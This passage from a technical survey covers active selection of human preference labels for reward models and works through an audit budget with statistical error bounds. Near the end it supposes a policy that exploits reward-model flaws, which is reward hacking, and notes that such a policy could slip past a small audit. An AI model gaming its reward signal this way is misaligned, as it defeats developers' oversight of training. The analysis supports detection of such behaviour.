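Active selection did help in one fragile case. With a two-billion-parameter Gemma policy and one of the reward models, random selection lowered accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed.

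Label noise is another reason for null results. *ActiveDPO* notes that different selection methods should perform alike on very noisy data. Gleave and Irving also found no benefit on recorded human choices. The largest reported savings come from simulated raters, and results with human labels are mixed.

### Who asks live raters

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues asked live raters to compare pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They chose the most uncertain pairs, those on which an ensemble's predictions varied most. The researchers called this a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. They would have preferred to choose each question by its expected value, meaning how much the answer would improve later decisions, but left that to future work.

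For language models, the record is thin. The table shows who supplied the labels in the studies discussed in this section.

| Study | What the rule decided | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Which clips to compare | Live raters, and simulated ones |
| Gleave and Irving | Which comparison to reveal | Recorded human choices |
| Zhao and Jun | Which comparison to reveal | Recorded human choices |
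| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Which two of 100 responses | Simulator |
| Asghari and colleagues | Which two of 16 responses | Simulator |
| Duan and colleagues | Whether to label a solution | Reasoning model |
| Xu and colleagues | Whether to consult a judge | Reasoning model |
| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Which two of 30 responses | Judge model |
| Oh and colleagues | Which prompts and pairs | Reward models and GPT-5 models |

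Recorded choices come from real people, but the rule can only select from pairs that someone has already labeled. A developer can't use it to get a comparison of two new responses, which they would want when a policy starts to produce unfamiliar text.

No large laboratory appears to have described publicly a production system that uses a reward model's epistemic uncertainty to choose what live raters see. Asghari and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and drew their prompts from a collection used in post-training, but their experiment used a simulator. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes human annotation and an adaptive step that retrieves further examples, but it reports how a dataset was curated and does not test an uncertainty estimate. Laboratories publish little about how they collect labels, so some may well use such a system privately.

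Waiting for human labels is one practical obstacle. Asghari and colleagues update their models after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take about 310 rounds. If people labeled around the clock and each round took an hour, the labeling would take about 13 days, and the training hardware would be idle for most of that time. Larger batches shorten the wait, but the uncertainty estimates are then updated less often, and variety within each batch matters more.

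### Three hundred labels for ten thousand outputs

Suppose a policy has written 10,000 outputs and the developer can collect 300 human labels, which take 25 hours at five minutes each. The reward model compares each output with a reference response to the same prompt and estimates the uncertainty of the score difference.

A reasonable plan is to set the threshold at the 97.6th percentile, which selects the most uncertain 2.4%, or 240 outputs. The other 60 labels go to a random sample of the 9,760 outputs below the threshold, to audit them. Using all 300 labels on uncertain outputs would only lower the threshold to the 97th percentile. The 60 extra outputs would be the least uncertain of those selected, so using their labels for the audit loses little.

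Before sending out the 240 for labeling, the developer should check them for near-duplicates. If half of them are answers to similar prompts, it is better to label only a few of those and use the remaining labels on items further down the list.

Say that raters find the reward model wrong on 72 of the 240 uncertain outputs and on none of the 60 in the audit. The audit then supports two conclusions. With 95% confidence, the error rate below the threshold is at most

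1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

Since 30% of the uncertain outputs were wrong, the estimate has concentrated errors at least sixfold, so it is useful on these outputs.

The audit doesn't show that the remaining outputs are free of errors. A rate of 4.9% would mean about 475 wrong outputs, more than six times as many as the 72 that the raters found. Much lower rates are easy to miss as well:

| True error rate below the threshold | Wrong outputs among 9,760 | Chance that an audit of 60 finds none |
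|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 49 | 74% |
| 1% | 98 | 55% |
| 2% | 195 | 30% |
| 5% | 488 | 5% |

A policy that exploits a single flaw in the reward model in one of every 200 outputs would pass this audit about three-quarters of the time.

The developer would also overstate the error rate by pooling the two groups. Dividing 72 errors by 300 labels gives 24%, but most of those labels went to outputs chosen because they were likely to be wrong. The correct estimate adds the 72 known errors to the number of errors below the threshold, which is anywhere from 0 to 475. The overall error rate is therefore between 0.7% and 5.5%.

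All of this assumes that raters can recognize errors. If they catch only half of the reward model's mistakes, the upper limit doubles to 9.7%. On matters of taste, a single rater may also contradict a correct verdict. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every audited verdict a probability of 0.95, on average three of 60 raters will disagree with it. Counting an error only when two raters independently contradict the model avoids most of these false errors, but 60 labels then cover only 30 outputs, and finding no errors among them gives an upper limit of 9.5%.

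To show that the error rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 audited outputs with no errors, nearly the whole budget. Auditing 60 outputs at each of five successive checkpoints would supply 300, but the result would describe the average error rate across the five. If the policy learned a new exploit just before the last checkpoint, only the last 60 labels could reveal it.
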